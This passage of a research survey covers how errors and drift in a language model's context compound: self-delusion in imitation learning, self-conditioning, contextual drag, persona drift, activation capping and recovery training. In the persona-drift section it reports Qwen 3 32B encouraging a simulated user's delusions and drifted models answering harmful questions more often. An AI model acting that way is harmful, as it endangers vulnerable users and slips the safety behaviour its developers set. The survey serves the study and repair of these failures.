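*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model should not draw this inference from its own output. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, which don't include this knowledge, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

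When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, gives no information about where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means that the action did not come from its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

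as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention drops the factor P(a | θ), so the model learns from the effects of its action but not from having taken it.

They also tested a choice among five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that treated them as interventions found the best machine all three times.

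The first imitator got stuck because it became more confident in a machine after losing on it. Choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other machine, by 6, while a failure to pay out divides those odds by only 3.

In the example of the two writers, treating the model's statements as interventions would keep the probability that the writer is careful at 90%. Each statement would still have a 14% chance of being wrong, but one mistake would not make the next more likely. The user's words would still count as evidence. If the text already makes the source clear, treating the model's statements as evidence too would give nearly the same result.

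Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to conditioning on a goal, such as a high return. Choosing the goal is also an action, so a model that treats that choice as evidence can draw false conclusions about the task. For instance, it might act as though the task were easy.

#### Training with an expert present

Their remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model chooses an action and the run continues from there. An expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done. Training applies the usual prediction loss to the expert's action and to the observations, but not to the model's own actions, which remain in the history.

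This method needs an expert throughout training, not just recordings, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. More data would not solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem open.

Two later papers propose ways to address this problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to infer the hidden fact, both from the recordings and while the imitator is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a developer can first train a model on recordings, which teaches it the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and then remove the false inference with a little further training in live interaction.

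### Buggy code and wrong sums

Evidence that errors in the context lead to more errors goes back at least to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 158 programming problems. Before each problem, the researchers placed three other problems with solutions that were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one.

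Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions, and telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. This drop in quality grew with model size, although *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code in the training data, so a better predictor should reproduce this pattern more closely. But the researchers wrote the bugs, so the experiment tested how Codex responds to someone else's mistakes rather than its own.

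*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate models were after errors that appeared to be their own. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

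The models became less accurate as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Scale largely solved the problem of losing accuracy over long histories, but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

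Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the pattern. The models' written reasoning also did not refer to their earlier answers.

The researchers then read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic tests. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because it is often unclear which step was the mistake.

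### When reasoning doesn't protect the model

Reasoning helps less when the earlier error is an attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. The study used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time.

Most of the open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B lost the most, falling from 52% to 18% on problems from a 2024 competition. The leading commercial models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% on one set of 13 problems and hardly changed on some others.

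Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not fix the problem. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were still closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. This looks more like copying than an inference about the writer, because inferring that the writer was careless would not explain the resemblance to that particular mistake.

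Chatbots have the same trouble when a user does not correct them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. The drop grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Even wrong answers picked at random, which the model might never have given on its own, had an effect.

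But a single error doesn't always ruin an answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a correct written solution and had the model continue from there. The model bypassed the error and reached the right answer 45% of the time, openly corrected it 27% of the time, and carried it through to a wrong answer 28% of the time.

### Drifting out of character

Developers train assistants to be helpful and cautious, but these traits can weaken during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this change inside three open models. They recorded each model's average internal state while it played many roles, such as a ghost or a pirate, and while it answered as itself. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, the *Assistant Axis*, which they used to measure how far the model was from its usual role.

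They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their usual role when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. In one case, Qwen 3 32B came to encourage a simulated user's delusions, even after the user said their family was worried.

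In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant role were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The kind of role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

The model's earlier replies do not seem to be the main cause of the drift. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The user's message is partly a response to the model's earlier replies, so those replies may still contribute indirectly.

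Coding sessions can change a model's manner too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of real coding sessions to ask questions such as what the model's favourite programming language was. Models were more likely to name a preference after a real session than after meaningless filler, when they tended to say they had none. In a session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3.

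Accumulating errors would not explain this result well. Across all 57 sessions, the change was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A model also does nothing wrong by admitting that it likes Python. The size of the change is uncertain too, because AI judges disagreed even about its average direction across the sessions.

### Reminders and fresh starts

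The simplest repair is to restate the original request. Ding and colleagues found that a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's manner almost completely in nearly all the models. For some output-format rules, though, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well, so the reminder seems to act as a general reset.

A reminder may help even if the model has made no mistakes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the original instruction has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

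Restoring accuracy is harder. In the example of the two writers, a careful writer would have to be 25 times as likely as a careless one to include a reminder after two errors for it to bring the probability back to 90%. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their total at every turn. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the extra text used up its context and its accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

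Clearing the context removes the errors. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 stayed accurate for longer. This worked because the task required only the latest total, but in most conversations the model still needs earlier information. Coding tools often replace old text with a summary when the context fills up, but Ding and colleagues found almost no average change in the assistant's manner across 169 such summaries.

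Cheng and colleagues tried two methods for keeping the useful parts of a wrong solution. In one, the model rewrote the solution before using it. In the other, it planned its own approach first, then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved.

| Context | Competition maths (HMMT 2025) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier solution | 58.6 | 47.0 |
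| Wrong solution, with instructions to check it | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Wrong solution, without those instructions | 42.3 | 26.7 |
| Rewritten solution | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Filtered solution | 45.8 | 43.7 |

The third row is the fair comparison for the two repairs, because neither included an instruction at the final step to check the solution. That instruction did more harm than good for this model. Filtering recovered most of the loss in science but little of it in maths, while rewriting recovered most of the loss in maths but little of it in science. Both methods at least doubled the computation needed for an answer.

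### Holding the internal state in place

Lu and colleagues corrected drift without changing the text. At each step, software measures how far the model's internal state h lies along the Assistant Axis v. If this falls below a threshold τ, the software raises it to τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

*Activation capping* leaves the state unchanged if it is already above the threshold. The researchers applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

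Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall overall. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate how well capping works. They had only case studies of drift during conversations, in which the model gave safer replies when the conversations were replayed with capping.

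The method adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial models don't have. None of the models tested used reasoning. The method also would not correct a wrong sum, because a model can make arithmetic errors while fully in its assistant role.

### Training a model to recover

Developers can also train models on what to do after an error. The obvious way is to plant errors in correct solutions and follow each with a correction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this with three small models on multiplication and Sudoku in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained the models to write "Ah! I made a mistake" after a planted error and then give the right step, but did not train them to produce the error.

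Accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the models on Sudoku, but otherwise hardly improved. The models had learned to recognise planted errors but not the errors that models make naturally. On Sudoku, one model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of itself trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, the planted errors had included nearly all the mistakes that such models make, so the failure is not explained by types of error being absent from the training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training errors must match the particular mistakes a model makes in each context.

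Newer methods therefore start from the model's own failures. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model on correct continuations of its own faulty reasoning. *ReTerm* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. It restores the situation in which the agent failed, has a stronger model continue from there, and keeps about 10,000 of the best recoveries for training. This closely resembles Ortega and colleagues' remedy, since an expert shows what to do in a situation that the learner created. It also has a similar drawback, because the developer needs a stronger model to act as the expert.

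This sort of training does not always work. *PivotOPD* (2026) restarted agents eight times from the point just after each of 72 serious mistakes to see how often they recovered. After standard training, in which a stronger model taught the agent using the agent's own attempts, recovery improved for 20 of the mistakes, got worse for four and stayed the same for 48. The paper's method, which concentrates on the turns where a serious mistake occurred, improved recovery for most of them.

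Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged an earlier solution to be wrong. Its score on the 2024 competition problems rose from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it achieved with no earlier solution. But the training also made the model worse at using earlier solutions that were correct.

Reinforcement learning may make better use of planted errors than imitation does. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers in the context and rewarded models for reaching the right one. When the context contained errors, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This may have worked where Wu and colleagues' method mostly failed because the model had to work out the correction itself instead of copying a fixed one. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

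Most of this work concerns accuracy, but *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same idea to conduct. It saves passages in which the model has begun to reason towards an unsafe answer, restarts the model from them, and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching a safe answer instead. This gives the model practice at behaving well after a lapse, which it would rarely get from examples of good behaviour alone.
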